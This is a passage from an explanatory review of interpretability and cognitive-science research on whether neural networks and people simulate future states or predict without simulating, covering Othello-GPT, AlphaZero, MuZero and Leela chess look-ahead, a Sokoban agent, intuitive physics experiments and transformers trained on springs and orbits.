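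Maar also found a mechanism closer to updating. The attention layers seem to copy each disc's colour from the network's estimates at earlier moves, as a weighted average that favours recent moves and moves that flipped the disc. In one example, the network wrongly estimated at move 18 that a disc was white, then corrected it to black at move 19, apparently using its record that the disc had flipped at move 16. A simplified model of this mechanism approximates the real attention layers, matching them on 82% of occupied squares.

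If this is right, the network produces a draft of the board for each move in the list, and each layer improves every draft using the previous layer's drafts for earlier moves. Earlier boards influence later ones, as in a rollout, but the network doesn't finish one board before starting the next. Whether this counts as a coarse simulation depends on how much the final board relies on the intermediate boards, and nobody has measured that directly.

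Other findings are compatible with both accounts. Nanda and colleagues could read from the network's activity which discs the latest move flips. When they removed this information for a disc, the predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal if that disc had not flipped. This looks like part of an update from one board to the next, but local rules could produce it too. They also found that from about move 30, the network sometimes identifies all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it identifies the complete board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in a game, so the network may not need the whole board.

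Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, looked for the rules of the game in how the network's activity changes. Linear probes could tell legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish three kinds of violation. A simpler score, based on how far the activity moves between turns, ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that only compared each new move with its record of the board could show the same signs, and the researchers left tests of causation to future work. They also found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves grows during the game, reaching 7.1% by move 58. An exact replay wouldn't get worse as the game went on, though part of the increase may come from skipped turns, which the list of moves doesn't mark.

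### How coherent is the board?

A network can output legal moves and still have a poor model of the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four on a grid 1,000 rows high. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random, without any record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns rarely fill up.

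"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proposed two stricter tests. A network should allow the same continuations after two openings that lead to the same board, and when two openings lead to different boards, it should recognise continuations that are legal after only one of them. In the paper's main experiment, transformers trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan chose a legal next turn nearly every time, and probes could read the current intersection more than 90% of the time. Yet even the best of these networks failed the first test half the time, and a street map reconstructed from its routes contained physically impossible streets.

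For Othello, the result depended on the training data. The synthetic version of Othello-GPT scored 0.98 out of 1 on the same-board test, and it identified essentially all the continuations that separate different boards. The championship version scored 0.00 on the first measure and 0.27 on the second. When Vafa and colleagues gave each move a 1% chance of being replaced with a random legal one, 99% of the synthetic version's games stayed legal to the end, compared with 66% of the championship version's. At that rate, about 45% of 60-move games contain a replacement, so most of the championship version's games that contained one included an illegal move.

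The criticism therefore applies to the championship version, while the best-known findings about the internal board come from the synthetic one. Probe results already differed between the two versions, and even the best non-linear probe had an error rate of 9.4% of squares in the championship version.

A follow-up study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), tested what networks carry over to new tasks. It trained five kinds of network on Othello, including transformers, then trained them a little further on tasks whose answers depended only on the board. The networks often treated identical boards differently, and they tended to group different boards that allowed the same next moves. When one network was trained to output the whole board, the boards it got wrong often had the same legal moves as the correct ones. The paper describes the network as recovering "enough of" the board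 to find those moves.

This result is compatible with the good scores of the synthetic Othello-GPT, because the two studies measured different things. A network may represent the whole board for its original task and still rely on a cruder summary when it learns a new task from a few examples. But the result limits what we can infer from finding a world representation. Training rewards a network for representing whatever improves its predictions, which may be less than the full state.

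### From Othello to video

Othello-GPT shows that training on prediction alone can produce a representation of a state that never appears in the input. The same could happen in a video model, but probes and interventions are harder to use there. An Othello board has 64 squares with three possible values each, and the rules give the exact consequences of any change, whereas a filmed street has no such complete description.

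Othello-GPT's lack of search carries over less well to video models. Othello-GPT receives every move made so far, and its output concerns only the present board. A video model that starts from a single picture of a ball rolling towards a wall has to show where the ball goes next, without being given any later events. It needs the ball's future positions in some form, whether from a rollout, a formula or memory. Othello-GPT's ability to do without future states is therefore not evidence that a video model can.

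The training data also differ. The synthetic Othello-GPT was trained on random games, which reach many unusual positions, whereas championship games follow the habits of skilled players. Ordinary footage seems closer to the championship games, since people film some events far more often than others. If the pattern in Vafa and colleagues' results holds for video, a model trained on such footage may produce convincing clips while tracking the scene less coherently than the synthetic Othello-GPT tracks its board.

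Othello-GPT seems to find the board by improving many successive drafts in parallel, as whole-clip generators do with video. But in Othello-GPT, information passes only from earlier moves to later ones.

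## How does search look ahead, and can a network do it internally?

Search in a chess program is one of the clearest examples of simulation in the strong sense. But some neural networks trained on the results of earlier searches can play chess well without running a search. Researchers who looked inside one of these networks found signs that it looks ahead within a single pass through its layers.

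### A small search by hand

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move, called the prior, and a value, which estimates how the game will end. The search uses both to decide which lines of play to examine.

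*AlphaViT* (2024) divides the method into four steps. First, the program selects a line of play. Second, it adds one new position to the tree and evaluates it. Third, it passes the result back to the moves that led there. After repeating these three steps many times, it plays the move it has visited most. Papers on the method call each repetition a "simulation", but "round" is less confusing here because a repetition may be only one move long.

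To select a line, the program starts at the present position and keeps taking the move with the highest score until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. Leaving out a factor that is about 1.25 in small searches, the rule given by Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, is

score = Q + P × √N_total / (1 + N)

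Q is the average value the search has found through the move so far, or 0 if it hasn't tried the move. P is the prior, N is the number of visits to the move, and N_total is the number of visits to all moves from that position. The first term favours moves that have turned out well, and the second favours moves that have a high prior but that the search has rarely tried.

Suppose White can play A, which wins a pawn, or B, a quiet move. The network gives A a prior of 0.6 and B a prior of 0.4. Black has two replies to each, each with a prior of 0.5. Values run from 0 (White loses) to 1 (White wins), and on Black's turn the program uses 1 minus the value. The network rates the position after A at 0.8, which is far too high because Black's reply A2 is checkmate.

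| Round | Score of A | Score of B | Line followed | Value found | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A | 0.8 | 0.80 | – |
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.40 | A, A1 | 0.9 | 0.85 | – |
| 3 | 1.13 | 0.57 | A, A2 | 0 | 0.57 | – |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.69 | A, A2 | 0 | 0.43 | – |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.80 | B | 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 1.15 | B, B1 | 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.72 | 1.08 | B, B2 | 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.70 |

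In round 1 the scores are equal, so the program takes the move with the higher prior. In round 2, A scores 0.8 + 0.6 × 1/2 = 1.1, and the program adds the position after Black's reply A1. The network rates that position at 0.9, which raises A's average to 0.85. In round 3, Black's untried reply A2 scores 0.5, compared with 0.1 + 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.35 for A1, so the program tries A2 and finds the checkmate, which lowers A's average. One more visit to the checkmate lowers the average enough for B to overtake A in round 5.

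If the network rates every further position at 0.6, rounds 8 to 10 also go to B. After ten rounds, A has 4 visits and an average of 0.43, while B has 6 visits and an average of 0.65. The program plays B, although the network alone ranked A higher. During training, AlphaZero runs 800 rounds for each move.

This search meets both conditions of the strong definition. The state is the position on the board, and the rules of chess are the transition rule. The program computes the position after A from the current position, and the position after A2 from the position after A. The output also depends on these positions. If A2 had led to a good position for White instead of checkmate, A would have kept most of the visits and the program would have played it.

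Search does more than the strong definition requires, because it compares many possible futures and chooses among them. A video model would only need to follow one future to show a ball rolling into a wall.

### MuZero learns its own transition rule

AlphaZero's transition rule comes from its programmers, who gave it the rules of each game. Its successor MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced, has to learn one. A first function turns the present board or screen into a list of numbers, the hidden state s_0. A second function, g, takes a hidden state and a possible move to the next hidden state:

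s_k = g(s_{k-1}, a_k)

The function g also predicts any points scored at each step. A third function computes the priors and the value from each hidden state. MuZero then searches much as AlphaZero does, but uses g wherever AlphaZero would apply the rules of the game.

During training, MuZero applies g five times in a row, following moves from a recorded game. Training adjusts all three functions so that the predictions after each step match what the search recommended and what happened at that point in the game. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and did slightly better at Go. In Go it also played as well as a search that used the real rules when both had up to 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than the searches in its training. On Atari video games, searching beyond about 100 rounds did not improve play further, perhaps because the learned rule was less accurate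 there.

MuZero steps a hidden state forward and bases its moves on the result. Whether that state models the game is less clear, because nothing in MuZero's training requires it to match the board. Schrittwieser and colleagues wrote that MuZero can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics" that lead to the best planning. Its search can even continue past the end of a game, where no real position exists. But the hidden state must hold whatever is needed to predict the best moves and the likely winner several moves later, which is enough to call it a state for the purpose of choosing moves. MuZero therefore seems to qualify as a simulator that learned its transition rule from data. A video model would need a fuller state, because it has to draw everything in the scene, including the kinds of details MuZero can ignore because they don't affect who wins.

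### Running a search and learning its results

MuZero also played Atari games well when the researchers reduced its search to a single round, so that it just took the move with the highest prior. They suggested that the network had learned to "internalise the benefits of search".

AlphaZero's training is designed to produce this effect. In the example, the search ended with 40% of its visits on A and 60% on B, and those shares become the network's training target for that position. If π is the list of visit shares and p is the list of priors, training reduces the quantity

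-(π_A log p_A + π_B log p_B)

which is smallest when the priors equal the visit shares. With natural logarithms, the original priors of 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.75, and priors of 0.4 and 0.6 give 0.67. The next time a similar position comes up, the network should favour B from the start. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) explains why the targets are better than the network's own guesses: search concentrates its visits on the moves with the highest values, which works as long as the value estimates are accurate enough.

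Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, follows the same approach. Its policy network, the part that proposes moves, normally guides a search but can also play alone. The version most researchers have studied is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, trained on the results of searches guided by an earlier network. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues report in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) that the network reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess with one pass per move and no search.

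A network like this can give the result of a search without running one. Its training target contains the visit shares but not the lines of play that produced them. It might learn to prefer B because positions like the one after A, with an exposed king, usually turn out badly. Or it might learn to work out, within its layers, that A allows A2 and that A2 is checkmate. We can't tell which from good moves alone, just as we can't tell from a correctly drawn ball whether a model used a rollout or a formula.

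### Signs of look-ahead in a single pass

Jenner and colleagues looked for the second possibility in hard chess puzzles, where simple rules of thumb are likely to fail. Each puzzle has one winning move and a known best line. They kept the 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved but a smaller, weaker version did not. They counted each player's turn as a separate move, so the third move is the solver's second. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The network receives only the starting position and outputs only the first move, so h4 should matter to its computation mainly if it works out the later moves.

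Leela processes the 64 squares of the board as separate tokens, so researchers can change its activity on one square at a time. Jenner and colleagues did this using activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a second board with one small change, such as an added or missing piece, that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original board and replaced its activity on a single square, in a single layer, with its activity from the changed board.

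Replacing the layer 10 activity on the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Doing the same on the most important of the other squares in each puzzle, leaving out the altered square and the one where the first move lands, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

Jenner and colleagues next traced how this information reaches the first move. An attention operation has several heads that run in parallel, and each head has a table of numbers that set how much information passes from each square to each other square. One head in layer 12 often passes information from the third move's square to the first move's square. The researchers set that number to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by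 more than 1.5. Setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero together had a much smaller effect.

Other heads pass information between squares that are one move apart for a particular piece, such as a knight. In puzzles with more than three moves, the researchers took the heads for the piece that would be on the third move's square and blocked them from passing information out of that square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking heads for other pieces had little effect, so the network seems to work out what the piece would do once it arrived there.

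Finally, a probe given the network's activity and the square of the first move identified the square of the third move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 15% on a network with random weights.

These experiments show that Leela represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one, but not that it computes the positions in between. In a rollout, the position after the third move would depend on the position after the opponent's reply, but replacing activity on the reply's square had no comparable effect when that square differed from the first move's. Jenner and colleagues suggested that the reply may be obvious in most of these puzzles, or that hiding it from the network doesn't make the first move look worse. They didn't test whether the network compares different lines of play, and they chose positions especially likely to require look-ahead.

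Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments to longer lines. Replacing activity on the fifth move's square affected the choice of first move in most types of puzzle, though the size of the effect varied widely. Probes found some information about the seventh move's square, but their accuracy was low, and Cruz concluded that seven moves is near the network's limit. The head in layer 12 also seems to pass information back from the fifth move. It responds to similar patterns of squares whether they occur early or late in the line, which suggests that the network reuses a general mechanism for different moves.

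Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two moves of about equal strength. Disrupting the third move's square in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line, as expected if it weighs both. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) used a method that breaks Leela's layers into simpler components, and they likewise describe its reasoning as parallel in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*.

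Cruz's probes found information about the opponent's replies, the second and fourth moves, but his interventions showed no significant direct role for these replies when their squares differed from those of the solver's moves. He acknowledged that his experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. Leela clearly looks ahead, in the sense that it computes future moves to choose its present one, but it is unknown whether it does so through a rollout.

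### A plan built from both ends

The mechanism is clearer in a smaller network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes around walls onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues studied this network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). It learned the game from rewards alone, without being given a transition rule or search results to copy. The network is recurrent, meaning it runs the same layers repeatedly and keeps its internal activity from one run to the next. It runs its three layers three times before each action, which makes nine layers of computation in sequence.

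The network stores its activity in grids called channels, which match the game board. Taufeeque and colleagues found that many channels each stand for a direction of movement. A high number on a square in a "right" channel, for example, means a box on that square will later go right. Together, these channels contain a route for each box.

The researchers tested whether the network relies on these routes by erasing what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing 59 channels that hold routes reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the route channels still reduced it by 41.3%. Changing the numbers in the channels for box movements also made the network take a different action in 86.3% of cases.

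They then work out from the weights how the network builds a route. The first layers mark squares next to the boxes and the targets. A set of weights then extends each route one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, until the two ends meet. Other weights let a route turn a corner. When a route runs into a wall, the wall produces negative numbers that spread back along the route and erase it, so another can replace it. If two routes compete for the same box, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

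According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the weights that extend a route are part of a learned transition model, because they encode where a push in each direction moves a box. The forward half resembles a rollout of a box's position, since the network finds each new square from the previous one. The backward half runs in the reverse of game order, and the finished route shows all of a box's pushes on one map instead of a series of complete board positions. So the network has learned part of a transition rule and applies it repeatedly, but it doesn't play the game through from beginning to end the way AlphaZero's search does. The researchers also couldn't identify what 21 of the channels do, so their description is incomplete.

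### When the output ignores the look-ahead

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that Leela can work out the right move and then play something else. They cut off the contribution of the later layers and sent the activity from each intermediate layer straight to the part of the network that outputs moves. This showed which move the network would rank highest if its computation stopped at that layer.

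In 8,648 hard chess puzzles, an intermediate layer of the network favoured the winning move but the final output did not. About 87% of these puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in 68% the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one. In some, the move it rejected would have forced checkmate in two.

One of the 15 layers might favour the right move by luck, so the researchers repeated the experiments of Jenner and colleagues on these puzzles. The square of the third move again had an unusually large effect, and cutting the same single connection in layer 12 again lowered the chance of the correct move. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on puzzles that the network solved. The network was therefore looking ahead on these puzzles as a group. In 63% of them, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention operation, but lost first place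 in the final feedforward layer, which updates each square separately.

Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned preference for safe play, which suits most chess positions but not these. To test this explanation, they changed activity at layer 13 to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed, and failed 129 it had previously solved.

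This is good evidence that the preference contributes to the failures, but it may not account for all of the 71.7%. In the general set, the change also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Part of the improvement may therefore come from favouring aggressive moves in general, which puzzles tend to reward, rather than from recovering solutions the network had already found.

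The same puzzles show the difference between running a search and having learned its results. When the researchers ran the search that produces Leela's training targets, it put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move. The network would therefore have been trained toward that move if these positions had come up in training, and the full engine finds it given enough search time. The network alone fails because a general habit it learned from other positions outweighs what its own look-ahead finds.

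Finding a look-ahead process inside a network therefore doesn't show that the output follows it. The second condition of the strong definition has to be tested separately, and the result can vary from case to case. In the puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues collected, the look-ahead still raises the probability of the correct move, so the output depends on it slightly, but it doesn't decide which move the network plays. A wrong output also doesn't show that the process is missing, because a video model could in principle compute a ball's path correctly and then draw a more typical one.

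### What "it only predicts" leaves open

Leela's policy network is a feedforward predictor. Activity passes through its layers once, from first to last, and no separate program plays out moves before it produces an output. The network still computes future moves and uses them, at least in difficult positions. A feedforward predictor can therefore look ahead internally, even when its attention runs in every direction, as Leela's does.

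The chess results don't make it likely that video models look ahead too. Look-ahead may be unusually useful in chess, as Jenner and colleagues point out, and much of ordinary footage is easy to predict without it. Evidence of look-ahead would also be harder to interpret in a video model. Leela outputs only its next move, so finding the third move in its activity is informative. A video model has to output the later frames anyway, so finding a ball's later position in its activity doesn't show that the model used that position to work out anything else.

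## What evidence would separate a simulator from a predictor?

Two systems can give the same output for every input while working in different ways, so output alone can't show that a system runs a simulation. *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark, 2024) describes a simple case. Suppose a fixed multiplier w turns each x into y = wx, and someone who knows that x = 2 gives y = 6 wants to find y for x = 5. One way is to work out the multiplier, 6/2 = 3, and then compute 3 × 5 = 15. Another is to work out that 5 is 2.5 times 2, and then compute 2.5 × 6 = 15. The two methods always agree, but only the first computes w.

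The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also produce those outputs by the same process. (These terms are unrelated to the strong and weak senses of simulation.) The rollout and the formula for the hidden ball are weakly equivalent. To tell them apart, we need evidence about the process, such as how long it takes, what mistakes it produces or what happens when someone interferes with it. Psychologists have worked on this problem for decades to find out whether people run simulations in their heads.

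### The intuitive physics engine

Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, proposed that people judge physical scenes with an "intuitive physics engine" that works much like the engine in a video game. In their account, the brain represents a scene as objects with positions, shapes and masses, then runs a rollout by applying simple physical rules over one short interval after another. People can't see exactly where everything is, so the engine runs several times from slightly different guesses about the scene, and the person's answer summarises the results.

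To test this, the researchers built such an engine from ordinary physics software. They showed 13 people 60 towers of ten blocks each and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, whether each tower would fall. In each run, the model shifted the blocks at random, typically by about a fifth of a block's shorter side, and added a push about as strong as a light tap. It then ran the physics and counted the fallen blocks. The model's output was the average share of blocks that fell, so three runs with 10, 8 and 0 fallen blocks would give 60%.

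The model's answers had a correlation of 0.92 with people's average ratings. The correlation was only 0.64 when the researchers ran the same physics once from the blocks' exact positions, without random shifts or pushes. One tower would stand, but almost any small change would bring it down. Both people and the model with random shifts rated it one of the least stable towers. People's mistakes were therefore more informative than their correct answers, which any accurate method would have given.

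With the same settings, the model also predicted the direction people expected a tower to fall, to within 45 degrees for 89% of towers. It also matched their judgments about towers in which some blocks were ten times heavier than others, and about which blocks would fall off a table after a bump. A rival account, in which people judge from learned features of the scene such as the tower's height, did worse in every experiment. From the variation in people's answers, Battaglia and colleagues estimated that each judgment used only three to seven runs.

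These results are good evidence against that set of features, but they only compare one set of answers with another. A neural network that learned to copy the engine's answers could fit people's ratings just as well without simulating any physics, much as Leela's policy network reproduces the results of a search.

### Response times

A rollout takes time, so response times can provide evidence of simulation that the answers alone don't. *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models* (Davis and Marcus, 2015) describes a 1996 experiment by Daniel Schwartz and John Black. People saw two interlocking gears of different sizes, one with a knob on its rim and the other with a matching groove, and had to decide whether the knob would meet the groove when the gears turned. They could imagine the gears turning, which should take longer the further the gears have to turn. Or they could compare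 the distances along the rims from the point where the gears touch to the knob and to the groove. The knob and groove will meet if the distances are equal, and checking this should take about the same time for any angle.

The response times largely fitted these predictions. A realistic drawing encouraged people to imagine the gears turning, while a drawing that looked like a geometry problem encouraged them to compare lengths. People therefore seem able to use either a rollout or a shortcut on the same problem, and its presentation affects which they use.

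Hamrick, Smith and colleagues (2015), in *Think again?*, used response times to study how much people simulate. In their online experiment, 320 people watched a ball move inside a box for about three quarters of a second before a grey screen covered it. They then said whether the ball would go through a hole in the wall. The ball always had the same distance left to travel, but it would bounce off other walls zero, one or two times on the way. People took about 800 milliseconds to answer with no bounces, 1,027 with one and 1,252 with two.

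Uncertainty explains part of this increase. In the researchers' model, a person runs noisy simulations until one answer is ahead by a fixed number of runs, and a lead of two fitted best. Runs then come in pairs, which either agree and settle the question or cancel each other out. If a share p of runs predict that the ball goes in, the average number needed is

2 / (p² + (1 - p)²)

The model uses about 2.4 runs on average when 90% of them agree and 4 when they are evenly split. As it predicts, people were slower on trials where their answers were closer to an even split. A model with only one run per judgment fitted the response times almost as well overall (a correlation of 0.66 compared with 0.67), but it couldn't explain the differences between trials with the same number of bounces.

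Each bounce also added about 150 milliseconds that uncertainty didn't explain. An engine that updates the ball at equal intervals shouldn't need this extra time, because the ball travelled equally far at the same speed in every trial. An engine that jumps from one bounce to the next should need it, but so should a person who traces the path as straight lines and works out a new angle at each wall without imagining the ball in motion. The response times suggest that people work through the bounces in sequence, but don't show what they compute at each one.

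### Objections to simulation in people

Davis and Marcus argue that much of the newer research relies on accuracy alone, which many processes could produce. In one experiment they cite, people predict where the weight on a pendulum will land if someone cuts the string. A physics engine could compute this, but so could two formulas, one for the swing and one for the fall. People's predictions alone can't show which method they use, although Davis and Marcus suggest that response times might.

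Davis and Marcus also point out that people's accuracy varies with the task even when the physics is the same. When people draw the path of the falling weight, they often get even its general shape wrong, but they do much better when they place a bucket to catch it. If a single engine produced both answers, it's hard to see why they would differ so much. In another experiment, people predicted whether a bouncing ball would reach a green or a red target first. When obstacles forced the ball to reach one target first whatever path it took, people answered correctly much earlier than a simulation model predicted, apparently because they noticed that only one outcome was possible. Davis and Marcus accept that people sometimes simulate, but conclude that simulation is at most a small part of a larger system.

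In 2020 Ethan Ludwin-Peery and colleagues reported that people sometimes judge two physical events together to be more likely than one of them alone. Someone who counted outcomes over a single set of simulations couldn't make this mistake. If a ball hits a block and the block falls in four of ten runs, the block falls in at least four of them. Someone who ran a fresh set of simulations for each question might make the mistake by chance, but it shouldn't persist in the average over many people.

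People might rely on rules instead of simulation. *Object geometry serves humans' intuitive physics of stability* gives the example of someone who has seen a half-supported cup fall off a table and expects a half-supported plate to fall too. Such a rule covers only similar situations, but *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* points out that a set of rules about very general physical behaviour might be about as flexible as simulation.

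Halely Balaban and Tomer Ullman's *The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination* (2025) also suggests that people can imagine very little motion at once. In nine experiments, 313 participants watched one or two moving balls disappear and had to continue the motion in their minds. Their estimates for a single ball were close to the truth. With two balls, their responses best fitted a model that moves one ball and then the other. Bonus payments made little difference, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Researchers uncover surprising limit on human imagination* (2025), and people did much better when both balls stayed visible.

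This limit is hard to reconcile with a full simulation of a falling tower. The blocks push on one another as they fall, so an engine has to compute all their paths together, as Davis and Marcus note. People might simulate only a few blocks or treat part of the tower as a single object. Judgments about towers may also depend on a faster process that people can't use when they deliberately imagine moving balls. Ullman still favours the theory that the brain runs simulations like those in a video game.

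### Mental Pong

Researchers can test these ideas with neural networks by training some to track a hidden object and leaving others to solve the task however they can. Rajalingham, Piccato and Jazayeri (2022), in *Recurrent neural networks with explicit representation of dynamic latent variables*, did this with a game based on Pong. A ball crosses the screen, sometimes bouncing off the top or bottom, and disappears behind a rectangle for about the last 0.9 seconds. The player moves a paddle up or down to meet it. As with the ball and the wall, a player could follow the hidden ball from moment to moment or calculate where it would end up directly from how it was moving at the start.

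Twelve people and two monkeys played from the same 200 starting positions and velocities. The researchers recorded the average error for each start, including whether the paddle ended up too high or too low. Across starts, the monkeys' errors had a correlation of 0.89 with the people's, close to the 0.95 correlation between people. The monkeys also did as well on 150 starts they had never seen as on those they had practised, which makes memorisation unlikely.

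The researchers then trained several hundred small recurrent networks to find where the paddle should end up. They also trained some of them to report the ball's position during the trial, in some cases even while it was hidden. Networks could learn the task with or without this extra training. For every network, the researchers measured how accurately a linear probe could read the hidden ball's position from the network's activity. This accuracy explained 36% of the variation in how closely the networks' errors resembled people's, and 39% of the variation in how closely they resembled monkeys'. The networks' performance on the task explained almost none of this variation.

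Networks that were about equally good at the game made different mistakes, and those that kept a readable record of the hidden ball's position tended to make the same mistakes as people and monkeys. This supports the idea that primates track the ball, but most of the variation remains unexplained. It also doesn't show that the networks needed the tracked position to find the end point, because a network trained to report both could compute them separately.

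A later study, *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex* (Rajalingham, Sohn and Jazayeri, 2025), recorded 1,889 neurons in two monkeys during the game. A single linear decoder, which works like a probe, could read the ball's position whether the ball was visible or hidden. Its readings had a correlation with the true position of 0.97 horizontally and 0.83 vertically. The monkeys often moved their eyes and hands along with the ball, but the decoder still found information about the ball after the researchers accounted for those movements.

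The same neurons also contained information about the end of the ball's path from about 250 milliseconds after the ball began to move. None of the trained networks showed this early signal. The monkeys may make a quick estimate of the end point and then refine it by tracking the ball, which would combine a shortcut with a simulation. But the signal may not be a prediction. When the researchers decoded the ball's early position and velocity and calculated the end point from those, they did almost as well as when they decoded the end point directly. The neurons might have represented only how the ball was moving, and the decoder might have worked out the end point from that. The researchers acknowledged that they couldn't settle this without changing the neurons' activity.

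### Springs and orbits

Changing a network's activity is much easier than changing a monkey's. Kantamneni and colleagues used interventions to find out which of several methods small transformers use to predict a weight bouncing on a spring. They trained 25 networks on series of positions and velocities, recorded at regular intervals, and each network had to predict the next pair. If x is the weight's distance from its resting point, v is its velocity and ω measures how fast it oscillates, then without friction

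rate of change of x = v

rate of change of v = -ω²x

The researchers considered three ways to get from one state to the next. A linear multistep method combines several past states with their rates of change. A Taylor expansion uses only the present state, but adds corrections for how its rates of change are themselves changing. The matrix exponential gives the exact answer by multiplying the present position and velocity by four numbers. For an interval Δt,

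next x = x cos(ωΔt) + (v/ω) sin(ωΔt)

next v = v cos(ωΔt) - ωx sin(ωΔt)

For example, take ω = 1 and a weight that starts at x = 1 with no velocity. After a quarter of a cycle, the matrix exponential gives the exact answer, x = 0 and v = -1, while a Taylor expansion with three corrections gives about -0.23 and -0.92. After a full cycle the weight is back at x = 1, but the expansion gives about -18.7. The intervals in the training data ranged up to a full cycle, so a network that used the matrix exponential would have a large advantage over one that used the expansion.

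Each method has its own intermediate values, and probes found some trace of all three sets. The probes explained at most 84% of the variation in the matrix exponential's values, compared with 66% and 67% for the other two methods. The researchers then replaced part of each network's activity with a reconstruction from one method's values alone. With the matrix exponential, 18 of the 25 networks still predicted better than guessing, compared with 11 for each of the other methods, and the errors were about ten times smaller. When the researchers changed Δt or ω in the reconstruction, the networks' predictions matched the new value.

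Probes may have detected the other two methods only because their values are mathematically related to those of the matrix exponential. When the researchers made artificial activity that contained only the matrix exponential, probes found the other two methods in it about as clearly as in the real networks. So a probe can find signs of a method that a network doesn't use.

The evidence was much weaker for springs with friction, where the matrix exponential explained at most 16% of the variation in a layer's activity, compared with 78% without friction. All three methods are also transition rules, which calculate the weight's next state from its current one. Kantamneni and colleagues thought a transformer was unlikely to use the formula that gives the position at any time directly from the starting state, and they didn't include it in the comparison. The networks received the true state at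 every step and predicted only one step ahead, so the study identifies which rule they probably apply but doesn't show them applying it repeatedly to their own predictions.

A study of planets gave a less flattering result. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, which also tested networks on Othello, trained a transformer on the orbits of planets, and it predicted their paths very accurately. The researchers then checked whether it had learned anything like Newton's law of gravity, in which the force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance r between them:

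F = G m_1 m_2 / r²

Doubling the distance between two bodies should cut the gravitational force between them to a quarter. The researchers had the network predict forces, then used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law behind its predictions. The resulting formula made no physical sense. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that this happened even with a network the size of the language model GPT-2 and a training set of 20 billion tokens. It compares such a network to the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who described the shapes of the orbits but didn't have Newton's explanation for them.

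A network that had learned the shapes of orbits could place a planet without stepping it forward. But a network that hasn't learned Newton's law may still take steps, because a transition rule doesn't have to include forces. If an object moves at constant velocity, a rule can compute its next position from the last two as 2x_t - x_{t-1}. The orbit study measured whether the network had learned a law that would carry over to new problems. Networks that did better on this kind of test also did better when the researchers trained them on related tasks. But a network could pass without stepping the planets forward, and one that does step them forward could fail because its rule works only for familiar orbits.

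### Six tests

The experiments on people, monkeys and small networks suggest six tests for a video model.

| Test | If the model steps a state forward | If it predicts without simulating |
|---|---|---|
| Decode intermediate states that the video never shows | The states are there, and earlier ones appear before later ones | The states may be missing, or may all appear together |
| Edit one state and check what follows | Later states and frames change as the transition rule predicts | Later frames stay the same or change in some other way |
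| Add more events | The model needs more steps in sequence | The work may stay about the same |
| Change a constant, such as gravity | The same rule works with the new value | Predictions may return to familiar values |
| Generate several futures from one state | The futures separate at chance events, and each stays consistent afterwards | The model may repeat one typical future or mix several |
| Remove the suspected simulation | The model still draws the objects but gets their later motion wrong | The motion stays about as accurate |

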